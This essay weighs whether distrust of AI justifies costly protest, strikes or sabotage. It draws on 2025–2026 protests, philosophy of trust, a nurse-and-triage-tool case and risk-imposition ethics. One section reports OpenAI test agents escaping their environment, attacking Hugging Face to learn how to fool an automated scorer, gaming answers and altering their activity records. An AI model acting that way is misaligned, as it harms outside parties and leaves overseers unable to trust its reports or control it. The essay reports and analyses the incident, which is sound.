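# Can distrust of AI justify costly action against its deployment?

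## What counts as costly action against AI, and who bears the cost?

In 2025 and 2026, opponents of artificial intelligence (AI) marched on the offices of AI companies, fasted outside their headquarters, went on strike against employers who adopted the technology, and fought data centres. A few turned to violence. Much of this opposition starts from distrust, the attitude of expecting someone to fail in a commitment or duty. A traveller who distrusts a stranger expects the stranger's directions to be wrong, whereas one who merely lacks trust may have no opinion of them. Whether distrust can justify costly action depends on how well founded the distrust is, how dangerous the technology is, what good it does, and who loses when people try to stop it.

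### What the opponents oppose

The best-known protests concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and companies' work to build them. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and making images, whereas older software did one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses "frontier AI" loosely, for particularly capable general-purpose AI. Legislators need a more precise definition, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no such threshold, and lets the boundary change with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that a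 system receives. The loose definition is good enough for judging protest, but much of what people oppose as AI, including hospital software, is far from the frontier, and arguments based on the dangers of frontier AI do not apply to it.

Deployment means putting a system to use. It follows development, in which developers collect data, train and refine a model, and build it into a working product. A company can deploy a system externally, to customers, or internally, for its own staff and research.

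Someone may oppose one deployment, all deployment, or all further development, and each aim needs its own reasons. Marilyn Shuler, a New York nurse who lost her job after her hospital brought in new software, opposed one deployment. "We're not against technology," she said in an interview cited in Thubron's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*; her complaint was about "new tech without evidence". To make that case, she needs facts about one tool in one hospital. An opponent of all deployment has to show much more, namely that no use of the technology, even a good one, is worth having on the terms available.

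Opposition to further development is a separate case, because it can leave every existing product on the market. Stop the AI Race, a San Francisco protest group, demands only that the head of every major AI company commit to pausing frontier development if all the others credibly do so too, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race': Workers, students protest at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's US offices* (2026). Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»* reports that at one of the group's rallies in November 2026, a former software engineer named Zack M. Davis argued that only a treaty could save the world from extinction. He also praised today's technology and carried a placard made with its help. His position is consistent, because fear of future systems is no reason to avoid current ones. Likewise, a triage tool's mistakes are no reason to stop training new models.

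Press coverage often blurs these aims. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) described a striker who was asking Google DeepMind to halt development on condition that other companies paused too. Recursive self-improvement, in which a company uses its AI to build better AI, involves both deployment and development. According to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, Elliot Callender, who began a hunger strike there in November 2026, wanted the company to give up this practice, lobby for a treaty between two states, and warn its users about its product. He was not asking Anthropic to withdraw the product.

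The protesters are as mixed as their aims. Some fear human extinction. Others have lost work. Hunter Glenn's employer laid him off as a copywriter soon after it started using AI tools, but he told the Los Angeles Times that the threat to civilisation worried him more (*They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*, 2026). Residents near proposed data centres object to the water the centres would use and to higher utility bills. About thirty people gathered outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic listed its shares. Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) recorded complaints there about surveillance cameras, immigration enforcement and war.

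People who join the same protest can want different things from it. If a town turns a data centre away and the developer builds it in the next state, the neighbour who worried about her water has got what she wanted, but the marcher who fears AI will cause human extinction has gained almost nothing.

They also disagree about means. Pause AI, one of the larger groups, does not allow civil resistance or direct action. Morgan (2026) recounts in *Inside the AI resistance* that Guido Reichstadter met a fellow activist through Pause AI, that a shared interest in those methods drew them together, and that Reichstadter later helped found a separate organisation, Stop AI.

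### Who pays

Costly action is opposition that imposes a real loss on the person acting, the company they oppose, or third parties. Signing a petition hardly qualifies. The most useful way to sort costly actions is by who bears the loss.

The cost of some actions falls first on the person who takes them. A person who abstains from AI gives up whatever benefit it would have provided, and an engineer who resigns gives up a salary. A hunger striker risks more. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, ended his fast outside Google DeepMind's London office in September 2025 after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop.

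Boycotts, strikes and blockades are meant to impose a loss on a company. At Anthropic's listing, one protester called for a boycott of the shares. A single investor who takes part gives up a possible gain, but if enough investors do, the company raises less money. In January 2026, nurses in New York began a 41-day strike in which AI was one of the grievances. The strike targeted the hospitals that deploy the technology, and the companies that make it lost little or nothing. Protesters who blockaded OpenAI's offices targeted a maker directly and were put on trial.

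Costly action against AI can also harm third parties. According to The Week's *AI*, a round-up of American commentary from April 2026, opponents had stopped or delayed data centres worth $64 billion in two years. Investors bear part of that loss, as do the builders who would have had the work and the users who would have had the service. When a medical tool is delayed, patients bear the loss. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had this worry when he vetoed a bill in September 2026 that would have restricted AI in psychotherapy. He thought its terms were broad enough to harm legitimate clinical tools. Violence can endanger anyone in the target's home, as when someone fired 13 bullets into the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre.

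The burden of costly action usually spreads beyond the people who first bear it. When health workers strike, they lose wages and their patients wait. A hunger striker bears the physical harm, but the strike works by putting pressure on its target. Callender remarked that a fast of more than forty days would be "bad press for Anthropic". Knowing what form an action takes is therefore not enough to judge it. One also has to identify everyone it burdens and ask what entitles the actor to burden each of them.

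### From distrust to making others pay

The reasoning that leads from distrust to costly action has four steps:

1. I distrust this technology.
2. So I may refuse it.
3. So I may make its makers pay.
4. So I may make others pay.

Each "so" in the argument depends on an unstated premise. The first step is only a statement of an attitude. Philosophers disagree about whether one can distrust a machine, since a machine makes no commitments. In practice, people usually distrust those who built the machine or put it to use. That distrust is warranted when the available evidence about those people's competence, honesty and accountability supports it.

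Refusing to use AI is justified only if the choice belongs to the person refusing. For private customers it nearly always does, and they don't need distrust to justify refusing, because nobody needs a good reason to leave a chatbot alone. A teacher, soldier or nurse whose duties involve the technology may let somebody down by refusing it, and so needs grounds that the customer does not.

An opponent who wants to impose a loss on AI companies needs to show that they are doing something that makes this fair, such as wronging people or exposing them to danger without the right to do so. Distrust alone doesn't show this, because it is a fact about the opponent rather than the companies. "None of these companies have a right to do what they're doing," Reichstadter told Futurism during his fast, accusing them of knowingly endangering his life and his family's. That accusation, if true, would do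 much to justify making them bear a loss. A blockade still needs a stronger justification than a boycott, because a company has a right to use its own premises but no claim to anyone's custom.

The makers' guilt, however great, does not justify imposing a loss on the builder who loses a contract or the patient who waits longer, because neither has endangered anyone. The opponent needs a reason why these people in particular may bear a loss: they agreed to it, they stand to gain by it, or it prevents a harm so much greater than the loss that they could not reasonably object. Of the three hidden premises, this is the hardest to establish and the easiest to leave out.

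Three conditions, which philosophers developed mainly for war and self-defence, test whether a harm to others meets that standard.

- **Proportionality:** the harm an action does must not be excessive for the good it can be expected to do.
- **Last resort:** no less harmful action would have a comparable chance of success. This does not oblige anyone to try every alternative first, only to rule out the ones that would work about as well.
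- **Prospect of success:** the action must have a reasonable chance of achieving its aim.

If an action lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* by an amount *d*, its expected benefit is *d* × *H*. Suppose a blockade makes a disaster that would kill 1,000 people less likely by one chance in 10,000. The blockade saves a tenth of a life in expectation, and it could easily do more harm than that by holding up one ambulance. The reduction in probability may be close to zero even when the danger is very great. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, and Anthropic did not respond. On most accounts of proportionality, inflicting a harm on a bystander also weighs more than failing to prevent an equal harm.

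Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, remarked on a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures. This gap may not reflect a failure of nerve or sincerity, because belief in a catastrophe settles how large *H* is, but not whether a given protest would change anything or whether a milder one would work as well.

An act is permissible if doing it wrongs no one, and obligatory if failing to do it would be wrong. Trazzi's fast may have been permissible, but that doesn't mean he was obliged to continue after he fainted, or that others who share his fears were obliged to join him. An act is justified if it was right, or at least acceptable, in the circumstances, and excused if it was wrong but the person does not deserve blame, perhaps because they made a reasonable mistake. Opponents who plead their sincerity are usually offering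 an excuse, though they tend to present it as a justification.

### A nurse and a triage tool

A nurse in a Californian emergency department might distrust the AI tool her hospital has bought to rank arriving patients by urgency, because twice this month it put a patient with chest pain near the bottom of the list, and the managers will not tell her how they tested it. She could decline to use the tool, organise against it, or disable it.

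A clinician who declines to use the tool's ranking has to examine the patient and make her own. From 1 January 2027, California's Assembly Bill 1979 will require health facilities to take reasonable steps so that licensed staff keep their independent judgement when software informs care. The law gives her job less protection. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), Newsom vetoed a companion bill that would have banned retaliation against clinicians who rely, or decline to rely, on such a tool. He objected to the bill's standard of proof and to asking the labour commissioner to judge medical questions. Azra Bihorac, in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), points out that a clinician whose judgement is protected by law may still have to exercise it against a system that her employer has bought and wants everyone to use.

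The nurse's refusal is permissible, and it may leave her worse off. Sometimes it is obligatory. If she can see that a patient is having a heart attack, she must not leave him where the software ranked him. But her distrust justifies only setting the tool aside. She must still rank every patient carefully, because her suspicion could be wrong. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) reprints a statement by the bill's author, Mia Bonta, citing a 2023 study in which support from a systematically biased model cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. In the same study, carefully made AI slightly improved accuracy for certain disorders. Two bad rankings do not establish which kind of tool the hospital has bought.

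Organising shifts some of the cost to the hospital and, if nurses strike, to patients. It has a fair chance of success. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente called pickets for 1 September 2026 over staffing and AI in patient care (Vinasco, 2026, *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns*). Nurses at a Pittsburgh hospital won contractual limits on AI (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026, *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars*). The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored Assembly Bill 1979 against a coalition of hospital, insurance and technology interests. After amendments, the California Hospital Association moved from opposition to neutrality, the position listed in its *Bill Tracker*.

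Protections won by a strike may not last. The New York strike produced a contract with safeguards against AI, but within months Montefiore, one of the hospitals, laid off Shuler and 11 colleagues. Their union says software replaced them. Montefiore denies this, and Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) reports that the hospital's spokesperson did not address whether the software uses AI.

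Suppose the nurse instead takes the tool offline for the whole department one night. The risk falls on patients she will never examine, whose nurses had been relying on the ranking. If the tool is good, they are worse off. She has not shown that it is bad, so she cannot show that disabling it is proportionate. Nor is it a last resort, because she can still overrule the tool for her own patients and take her evidence to a doctor, the union or a regulator. The shutdown will also be brief, because the technicians will have the tool running again by morning.

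The verdict would be different if the tool had begun to discharge patients with chest pain by itself, which the new law would forbid, if nobody in authority answered the phone, and if the staff knew how to rank patients by hand. Switching the tool off would then succeed in preventing grave harm, the burden on everyone else would be small, and nothing milder would work in time. She would be justified in switching it off, and may well be obliged to.

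Or suppose she acts on a faulty alarm about those discharges. No one was in danger, and patients waited longer because of her. She deserves no blame, because any careful colleague would have believed the alarm, but she is excused rather than justified. A technician who knew the alarm was false would therefore have been right to stop her, and the next nurse who wants to pull the plug cannot cite her case as a precedent.

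## When is distrust of AI and its makers well founded?

The nurse complained that the triage tool had made mistakes and that her managers would not tell her how they had tested it. The first complaint is about a product, as it would be if a thermometer were faulty, while the second is about her managers, who owe her an answer. Opponents of AI often treat the two complaints as one, but showing that a product is faulty takes different evidence from showing that its owner is evasive.

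### Betrayal and disappointment

Most philosophers regard trust as reliance with something added. For Annette Baier, the difference is that a person who trusts can be betrayed, whereas a person who merely relies can only be disappointed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, whose owner may be annoyed if it breaks but has not been betrayed. Baier thought that we trust people to act out of goodwill towards us. This account fits friends better than companies, and critics point out that we trust strangers without assuming they wish us well.

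Katherine Hawley's account is easier to apply to a business. She held that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Carelessness can warrant distrust even without ill will. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* contrasts a politician who has promised to act democratically but has a history of corruption, and who deserves distrust, with a doctor who never undertook to supply opioids and suggests another treatment. Commitments can also be implicit or come with a role. A company that tests software able to attack other people's computers has a commitment to contain it, whether or not it has said so.

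The philosopher Jason D'Cruz offers a counterexample to the view that we distrust people whenever we don't rely on them to do what we think they are committed to doing. A financier buys insurance that pays him if certain borrowers default. He thinks they are committed to repaying and doesn't rely on them to do so, yet he doesn't seem to distrust them. The case is no longer a counterexample if distrust also requires expecting the borrowers to fail, because people insure against things they think unlikely. Many people who avoid AI are like the financier, in that they have chosen not to depend on it but need not think badly of anyone.

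The philosopher Russell Hardin based trustworthiness on self-interest. He held that people are trustworthy if they want to maintain a relationship and so treat the other party's interests as partly their own. On this view, a company that wants to keep its customers has a good reason to deserve their trust, but that reason doesn't extend to people outside the relationship. The company could look after its subscribers and neglect everyone who pays it nothing, including the owners of servers its software might attack.

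Whether distrust is well founded depends on who is distrusted and what they are expected to fail at. Evidence that OpenAI cannot contain experimental software, for example, is not evidence that it overcharges. The answer also depends on whether distrust has to be correct or only reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when the other party is in fact trustworthy. Similarly, someone can have strong evidence for distrusting a company that is quietly keeping its commitments. People deciding what to do have only the evidence to go on, so they should be judged by how they use it.

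Trust is not good in itself. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, Onora O'Neill points out that the people who gave their savings to the swindler Bernard Madoff suffered from trusting too much. She prefers trust that is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused", which requires first judging how trustworthy people are. A campaign to raise or destroy public trust in AI is therefore flawed if it doesn't help people tell careful companies from careless ones.

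### Can anyone distrust a machine?

Some philosophers call it a category mistake to trust or distrust an artefact, because things like cars don't take part in the moral life in which people wrong and forgive one another. Karen Jones left a little room for trusting artefacts. She wrote, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". She counted firms and government bodies as having the kind of will relevant to trust.

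Hawley was less sure about organisations, and doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups at all. If she is right, people can find OpenAI unreliable but cannot strictly distrust it. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts that the burden of proof now falls on those who think groups can be trusted, and tries to meet it by appealing to the commitments that groups have. His reply is persuasive for companies, which sign contracts, publish policies and answer for them in court. Present AI systems do none of these things. Users can sensibly ask how often a system fails and whether its account of its own work matches the logs, but they have to go to the people who run it for an explanation or a remedy.

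In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) attach distrust to a usage practice, meaning a system as particular people use it in a particular setting. They think both sides of this dispute focus on the wrong thing. Suppose a health insurer uses software to estimate each customer's risk of illness, then raises premiums or refuses cover based on the estimates. Even if independent agencies have certified the software, customers have reason for distrust, because the insurer makes more money when the estimates are too high. That reason would disappear if a doctor used the same software to decide whom to screen for cancer.

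Paaßen and colleagues argue that distrust always rests on trust in something else. A doctor who rejects an AI diagnosis trusts her own experience of the disease. A computer scientist with no medical knowledge may reject it because he recognises a flaw in the image. People with neither kind of experience may have to rely on what they have seen of a technology's social effects, or on what reporters and campaigners tell them, so their distrust is only as good as those sources. Paaßen and colleagues admit that many people lack the means to develop well-founded distrust, and that workplace rules may oblige people who do have such distrust to use the system anyway.

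Their idea of healthy distrust includes the feeling that something is wrong, even before anyone can say what. One objection is that useful systems would go unused until everyone got over their unease. They reply that many current uses of AI deserve the delay, given past cases of discrimination, surveillance and data theft, and how often enthusiasts propose new uses on vague grounds. This reply is convincing for an insurer's scoring system but less so for a tool that has done well in careful trials, and they put no limit on the delay. Unease is a good reason to ask for time and an explanation, but once the explanation has held up to checking, unease alone should not delay other people's use of the tool.

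The insurance case also shows why someone who says "I don't trust AI" may be thinking of several different parties. Each has its own ways of failing:

| Object | Competence | Honesty | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Does it do this task reliably? | Do its reports match the logs? | None of its own; its operator must answer |
| Company | Can it control what it builds? | Does it disclose faults that it could hide? | Can outsiders investigate and impose a penalty? |
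| Regulator | Does it have the staff and powers to inspect? | Does it admit what it cannot check? | Can courts or voters correct it? |
| Experts | Do they know this field? | Do they declare who pays them? | Can others repeat their work? |

### What the July break-in is evidence of

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on cybersecurity problems, some of which may have been impossible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents exchanged about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems. Investigators from the research organisations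 METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents also altered records of their activity.

Nobody should accept such a system's own account of what it has done. But one of the models was an unreleased prototype, and both ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, in some cases with far larger computing allowances than customers get. The episode therefore shows a good deal about what can happen inside a laboratory but little about whether a chatbot will summarise a letter correctly.

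The evidence on OpenAI's competence is worse. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not know for a week that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". By August, people had ample reason to expect it to fail at containing agents during tests. The company has since announced closer monitoring and stricter isolation. If these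 measures work, this distrust will no longer be well founded, but so far outsiders must rely mostly on the company's word.

OpenAI has a better record on honesty. It found the evidence against itself on 20 July and claimed responsibility the next day, on a page it later updated with the names of its outside advisers and a link to its findings (OpenAI, 2026). How much credit it deserves depends on whether a less honest company would have done the same, and even a dishonest one would have had a motive to confess, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and might have traced it.

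Suppose, for illustration, that an observer begins with even odds that the company is honest. She thinks an honest company would confess in these circumstances nine times in ten, and a dishonest one six times in ten. After the confession, her probability that the company is honest rises slightly, from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If the company had kept quiet and someone else had exposed it, her probability would have fallen sharply, to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%.

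Omissions from OpenAI's report also bear on whether distrust is well founded. Forlini notes that the 37-page report leaves out the prompt its researchers gave the agents, and that OpenAI did not reply when asked about prompts. The report includes no code and none of the agents' actual messages, though OpenAI's staff had shown some of those messages at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's account of the same events was shorter but included both code and evidence from its systems. Security may explain some of OpenAI's omissions, but outsiders still can't tell whether a badly worded instruction contributed to the attack.

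OpenAI made a concession by allowing an outside investigation, but it set the limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. They state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but the behaviour had emerged in May, so their remit excluded the period in which someone might have corrected it. Their work is good evidence about what the agents did but weak evidence about why OpenAI let it happen.

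A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American transport-safety investigators have, by law if companies would not grant it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a similar request from METR, for inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. An auditor who may examine only what the client selects will reveal less about whether the client is trustworthy. This matters because, as Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues, an audit has a bearing on trust only if it can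 reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Critics often say that AI companies' safety warnings are marketing, because customers will assume that software that frightens its own makers must be impressive, and will want it. Paaßen and colleagues mention a related suspicion, that industry and politicians talk about "trustworthy AI" to win over consumers as fast as possible.

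Both charges are about motives, but a warning can be true even if it is profitable. Readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's statement that its agents broke into Hugging Face, because Hugging Face published its own evidence. AI developers in general also say little about machines escaping control. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 kinds of AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. If such warnings helped to sell AI, one would expect more developers to give them. However, the sample has a serious gap because it excludes several leading developers that were not listed on a stock exchange, and those are the companies that critics usually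 have in mind.

Distrust of an AI company's warnings is best founded when they name no specific fault and the company gives up nothing by issuing them. A company that says its next model may be dangerous, and then sells it on schedule, has told its customers mainly that the model is powerful. If it halts a profitable training run or holds back a finished product, it gives up revenue, and observers have more reason to believe the warning. Promises work in much the same way. Suppose a company pledges to stop development if its safeguards fall short, and later publicly withdraws the pledge. On Hawley's account, it has not failed to meet a commitment, because it no longer has one. People may still discount its next pledge because it withdrew the last one.

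### Companies in general, regulators and experts

OpenAI's lapses are not evidence against its rivals, so someone who distrusts the whole industry needs broader evidence. Saeri and colleagues found that 32% of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledged no AI risk, and they estimate the share at 62% among the largest 1,000. Companies in the roles that a panel of 272 experts judged most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. This suggests a lack of candour, but a company may manage a risk well without disclosing it, or disclose it and do nothing. The figures justify asking these companies what they are doing, but don't prove that the silent ones are negligent.

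Saeri and colleagues point out that regulators and researchers cannot directly inspect how a company manages the risks of its AI, and that the work regulation requires happens inside the company. An advisory committee to the American securities regulator has called companies' AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent". The European Union's AI Act requires companies to give notices to users and technical documents to regulators, but not to report on the AI risks they face or create. A citizen who does not count on a regulator to catch the next escaped agent is being realistic. Whether she should distrust the regulator depends on whether it has undertaken to catch one. A regulator that has no power to inspect companies should be given more powers, and it deserves distrust only if it falsely claims to have inspected them.

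A poor record so far does not show that regulation is useless, either. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that listed companies in the United Kingdom cut their greenhouse-gas emissions by about 8% relative to their European peers after the country required them to report those emissions.

Experts are the hardest to judge, because a lay person who could check their work would hardly need them. But she can check how they behave, and *Unmitigated?* is a fair example. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, the research group also takes money from some of the companies it studied, and a language model did much of the first sorting of documents. Saeri and colleagues declare all of this and say that no funder influenced the results. They also had people check every classification and have published their data and code, so someone who distrusts the bank can redo the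 analysis. That is more useful than an assurance of good character. OpenAI did not offer readers the same chance when it left out the prompt.

Whether people should distrust AI is a separate question from how many do. Onora O'Neill doubted that surveys showing a collapse of trust meant quite what they seemed to. As Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill* recalls, she observed that people say they don't trust hospital consultants and are then cross when their operations are delayed. The supposed crisis might lie more in what people tell "inquisitive pollsters" than in any active refusal to trust. Similarly, someone can tell a pollster that she distrusts AI companies and still ask a chatbot for a recipe the same evening.

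Usage figures are no better than polls as a guide to whether distrust of AI is well founded. According to census figures cited by Saeri and colleagues, the share of American companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33% to 42% between January and August 2026. Some staff at those companies will have had no say in the decision, so the rise doesn't show that they trust AI. A poll can show that a grievance is widespread, which matters to a politician or a union organiser, but not that it is sound, so a protester who cites a majority has not yet given a reason for distrust.

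### How distrust goes wrong

Throughout the history of vaccination, people have distrusted powerful institutions, sometimes for good reasons, and drawn conclusions that harmed others. In *Vaccine Hesitancy* (2021), the philosopher Maya Goldenberg argues that parents who refuse vaccines do so out of mistrust. She rejects the common view that they are ignorant, irrational or hostile to experts, calling this idea of a "war on science" "both descriptively inaccurate and normatively unhelpful" (quoted in Nursing Clio, 2021). Her publisher, the University of Pittsburgh Press, lists discrimination in health care, fraud, research scandals and misconduct among the things that shook public confidence.

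De Melo-Martín (2021), in *Vaccine Hesitancy by Maya J. Goldenberg*, explains that health officials and parents were addressing different questions. Officials judged a rare side effect to be a reasonable risk for the whole population, while parents were asking about their own child. More data on the population could not settle the disagreement, because the parents were disputing what counted as an acceptable risk and who had the right to decide. AI companies, and hospitals that use their tools, can make the same mistake. If a hospital tells a nurse only that its tool raises average accuracy, she still doesn't know how well the tool assesses patients with chest pain.

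Goldenberg's account also shows that distrust led some of these parents to mavericks such as Andrew Wakefield, the British doctor who wrongly linked a childhood vaccine to autism. De Melo-Martín concedes that such people may have few trustworthy traits, and says they appealed to parents because they challenged institutional medicine and voiced fears it had dismissed. The parents hardly examined the mavericks, though they had scrutinized the institutions severely. Opponents of AI run the same risk when they check a company's statements line by line but accept a campaigner's claims because he opposes the company.

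The parents also gave too much weight to drug companies' misconduct. Misconduct is a reason to check a company's claims about a vaccine, but once independent scientists have checked them and found the vaccine safe, it is no longer much of a reason to doubt the vaccine. De Melo-Martín, who agrees with nearly everything in the book, calls untrustworthy institutions the real offenders. That excuses the parents too easily, because someone can have excellent grounds for distrusting an institution and still be wrong about its product, and when vaccination rates fall, other people catch the disease. Those who distrust frontier AI are in a stronger position in one respect, because no comparable body of independent research has shown it to be safe. Such research may exist for particular tools, such as one that reads scans, and a sceptic then has to address it.

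Motives can distort people's judgement without anyone noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that trust makes people resist evidence against those they trust, such as a brother. Distrust very likely makes people resist evidence in favour of those they distrust. An illustrator who has lost her work to an image generator has a reason to want its makers to be dishonest, whether or not they are. She may be right about them, and her loss gives her knowledge that a satisfied customer lacks, but she should examine claims that suit her a little more critically. Psychologists cited by Paaßen and colleagues found that a distrustful frame of mind helps people in unfamiliar situations, where routine methods fail, and makes them quicker to spot misinformation, but also makes them more likely to reject correct information.

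Distrust cannot be corrected if every possible event confirms it. When OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a determined opponent could call the admission a publicity stunt, and he would have called it a cover-up if the company had said nothing. If silence would have lowered his trust in the company, the admission should raise it at least slightly, as in the example of the observer who began with even odds. The same rule applies to the company's admirers, who cannot treat a clean record as proof of safety and also treat a disastrous one as proof of openness.

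An opponent can guard against this by saying in advance what would change her mind. In OpenAI's case, she might say she would trust the company's containment more if investigators who could trace the agents' behaviour back to May, and publish without needing permission, found that the remedies work. If they found this and she distrusted the containment as much as before, her distrust would no longer rest on the evidence.

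### What distrust permits

D'Cruz describes distrust as a tendency to withdraw from reliance or vulnerability, and warranted distrust justifies that withdrawal. A person who has good reason to expect a company to fail in its responsibilities may stop using its products, keep her data from it, refuse to take its word, and demand proof before she changes her mind. The company has to provide that proof if it wants her business or consent, and she can refuse both without proving that it is dangerous.

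In a rival theory drawn from Martin Luther King Jr.'s political writings, Meena Krishnamurthy defines distrust as the confident belief that others will not act justly. King distrusted white moderates in this sense, without supposing that they bore him ill will, and Krishnamurthy argues that such distrust can rightly move people to resist tyranny. Distrust of AI companies might likewise move people to blockade them. But King's resistance was justified because segregation was unjust, whatever anyone felt about moderates. Because he distrusted them, he concluded that waiting for them would not end it. An opponent of AI who reasons like King must first show the injustice, and can then use her distrust to help argue that the companies won't correct it by themselves.

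Distrust of an AI company also doesn't show how dangerous its AI is, since a careless company may make a harmless product and a scrupulous one may make something that nobody can control. The July break-in showed that OpenAI had failed to contain its agents and had been slow to notice. Those facts make another escape more likely than the company's assurances would suggest, but they don't show whether it would require a few days of repairs or kill many people.

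Action against a triage tool is also harder to justify when other people trust it. The nurse's colleague may have used it for a year without a bad ranking, and a patient may prefer it to a tired doctor. If the nurse thinks they are wrong, she can show them her two cases, but her distrust gives her no authority over their choices.

Withdrawal is a complete remedy only for people who were relying on the company. Paaßen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who called a possible harm a risk for those whose decision may cause it and a danger for those who may suffer it without having made that decision. OpenAI's tests were a risk for OpenAI but a danger for Hugging Face, which could not have kept the agents out by cancelling a ChatGPT subscription.

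## Does exposing people to AI risk without their consent wrong them?

OpenAI's tests put Hugging Face's servers at risk, and nobody asked Hugging Face whether it would accept that risk. Many opponents of frontier AI similarly complain that the companies are risking everyone's lives without consent. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs.

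Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a taxi driver who asks his three passengers if he can jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing all four of them. Any sane passenger would say no. Altman's product could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might endanger billions of people who have not been asked, and nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of disaster.

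Häggström finds one precedent for a gamble on this scale. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them judged this very unlikely, in a report that still called for more work, and the test went ahead. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that its model GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, called for further research, and released the model. Neither gamble ended in disaster, and it is not obvious that a gambler has wronged anyone if no one was harmed.

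### Is there a right against risk?

Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The chamber is empty and the neighbour never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that the neighbour has suffered neither harm nor fear, yet would surely think, if he knew, that the man had violated his rights. A passer-by could have used force to stop the man, and a court could punish him.

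McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, explains such cases by proposing that we have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek defends a similar right, arguing that imposing a risk on someone diminishes their autonomy. For example, someone who hides a trap on a path leaves walkers with fewer safe routes, even if nobody steps in it. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, cites Kumar's account, on which we wrong people when we fail to treat them as having the standing to demand a justification from us. On any of these views, AI companies may have wronged people even though no catastrophe has happened.

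The obvious objection is that a right not to be exposed to any risk without consent would forbid almost everything people do. Making toast could start a fire that kills the neighbours, and every driver endangers pedestrians.

McCarthy replies that rights are not absolute. Someone who will die without a drug may take a little from an absent neighbour's ample supply, although this infringes the neighbour's property rights and creates a duty to compensate him. In general, infringing a right is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as a one-unit harm that is sure to happen. The burden from a country drive is so small that the driver's pleasure can justify it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as a critically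 injured passenger. Exposing a stranger to heavy radiation normally requires her consent, however much good it would do.

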